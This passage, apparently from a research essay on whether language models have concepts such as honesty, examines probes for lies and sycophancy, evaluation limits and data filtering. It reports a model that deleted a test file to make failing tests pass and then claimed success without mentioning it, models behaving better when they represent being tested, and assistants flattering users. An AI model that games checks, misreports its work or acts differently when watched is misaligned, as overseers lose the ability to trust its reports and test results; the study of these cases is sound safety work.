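Training can also change which cases a model treats alike. Probes trained on ordinary falsehoods scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in two Llama models before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 0.62 and 0.59 after it. Ying and colleagues suggest this change may help explain why assistants flatter people more, though they did not show that it causes the flattery. A developer who wants one general standard of honesty can't safely assume that training for helpfulness leaves it intact.

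A case in the Claude Mythos Preview report is closer to a question about values. The model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file isn't modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic found that a feature related to "self-aware rule breaking" was active as the model deleted the file. If the label is right, the model broke the rule while representing both the rule and its own violation of it.

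A model may also behave well because it represents its situation as a test. When Anthropic weakened internal directions that represent being tested or watched, an early version of the model behaved moderately worse in safety tests, especially by cooperating more with misuse, though the effect on deception was small. Signs that the model represented its situation as a test appeared in 7.6% of its turns in the filtered safety tests, but in only about 0.3% of turns in a sample of ordinary coding work. To the extent that a model's good behaviour depends on this representation, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

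A system can be reliably honest without having the concept of honesty. For example, a program that reads train times from a correct database never deceives anyone about trains. But the argument that a model will be honest in new situations *because* it has grasped honesty requires evidence that an internal state tracks dishonesty across varied cases, including ones unlike the training examples, and that changing this state changes what the model decides to do in those cases. Someone could trust the model based on this evidence and still deny that the state is a concept.

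### Combinations that no evaluation tried

A model that combines its skills well may be able to do things that nobody has tested. With 100 skills, the number of ways to choose three is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700.

One hundred skills can form 161,700 combinations of three, or 970,200 if it matters which skill plays which role. At ten minutes per combination, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 13 years to test the 161,700 once. Automated tests are much faster, but a real model has far more than 100 skills, and many tasks need more than three of them.

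Testing a sample helps most when dangerous combinations are common. Suppose ten of the 161,700 combinations are dangerous, and evaluators test 1,000 at random. They will miss all ten about 94% of the time. Even if 480 are dangerous, they will miss all of them about 5% of the time. In practice, evaluators look for combinations that seem likely to be dangerous. This is more efficient than testing at random, but it depends on their ability to imagine those combinations.

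Tests of single skills can also mislead about how quickly a combination is improving, because the skills' success rates multiply, as they did for shape, colour and size in Okawa and colleagues' experiment. Park and colleagues' models could produce combinations that ordinary prompts did not elicit, so a failed test does not show that a model lacks the ability.

Millière and Buckner note that we can't reliably predict all of a model's abilities before training it, although people can often trace an ability back to the training data afterwards. This complicates attempts to make a model safe by removing dangerous material from that data. A harmless example is a conjuror's trick that depends on a mirror, a hinged panel and a distraction. If developers remove every text that explains the trick, the model can still learn about mirrors, hinges and distraction from other texts. The trick is then a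 held-out combination, like the blue triangle, and a model that combines well may work it out.

They could remove everything about mirrors instead, but that would make the model worse at answering questions about telescopes and bathrooms, and a user could still explain mirrors in the prompt. Filtering should work better if the trick depends on a detail that is hard to infer, such as an angle the conjuror found after months of trial and error. It may also help to remove many related combinations instead of just one, since the image classifiers that Uselis and colleagues trained failed on new combinations when they had been trained on too few others. Language models may not fail in the same way.

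This risk does not depend on whether the model has concepts. If the model explains the trick correctly, it reveals the secret, even if it used a mechanism that nobody would call thought. Doubting that new combinations demonstrate concepts is therefore no reason to worry less about what a model can combine.

The mechanism still matters for predicting which combinations will work. A system that only adds up the contributions of a combination's parts, like the kernel models described earlier, will fail when the parts change one another's effects. If evaluators knew that a model worked this way, they could concentrate on the combinations it can handle.

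### Is behaviour all that matters?

These cases seem to support a deflationary view that safety needs only accurate predictions of behaviour and that talk of concepts adds nothing. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" for lie detectors that fits this view. A detector can be one useful tool among many even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying, because the aim is to prevent harm whatever the model believes. They add that a model could have harmful goals without being able to report them honestly, so searching for lies would not be enough anyway.

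Predictions about untested cases rest on a view of what the model has learned. Suppose two models give honest answers in every test, but one has learned to avoid statements it represents as false, and the other has learned to give answers its graders will accept. The two behave alike as long as the graders know the truth, but they may behave differently when a question is too hard for the graders to check. More tests with questions the graders can check will not reveal this difference. Vegner and colleagues argue more generally that evidence about a model's representations can help predict its performance on other tasks that draw on the same competence, even when the behavioural tests are imperfect.

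Cooney and colleagues also describe a "strong hope" that detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes. A single dangerous act might be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would give more reason to expect further attempts. They think current methods are far from fulfilling this hope. They also found an error in the code behind a prominent 2025 result. A probe had seemed to catch at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

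A deflationist can accept most of this. Engineers predict when a bridge will fail from how it carries loads, without attributing understanding to it. Knowing which components a model reuses could be equally useful, and so far nothing in the reply depends on those components being concepts.

Claims about a model's beliefs require that it possess concepts, at least if beliefs are made up of concepts. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so on that view a system without concepts could not lie. One claim they say safety arguments might need is that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. This would be true of a model with no beliefs at all, but it would not reassure us that the model was safe.

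Cooney and colleagues looked for beliefs by testing whether they showed up in new situations. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, might be lying, or might have learned only a reflex. Unlike a reflex, a belief should also affect answers to questions the model wasn't trained on. Their models with a secret about the user's gender used it in 60% to 78% of the held-out cases where they had the opportunity, such as translations. This is good evidence that the models reused the information, but whether they believed it depends on what else a belief requires.
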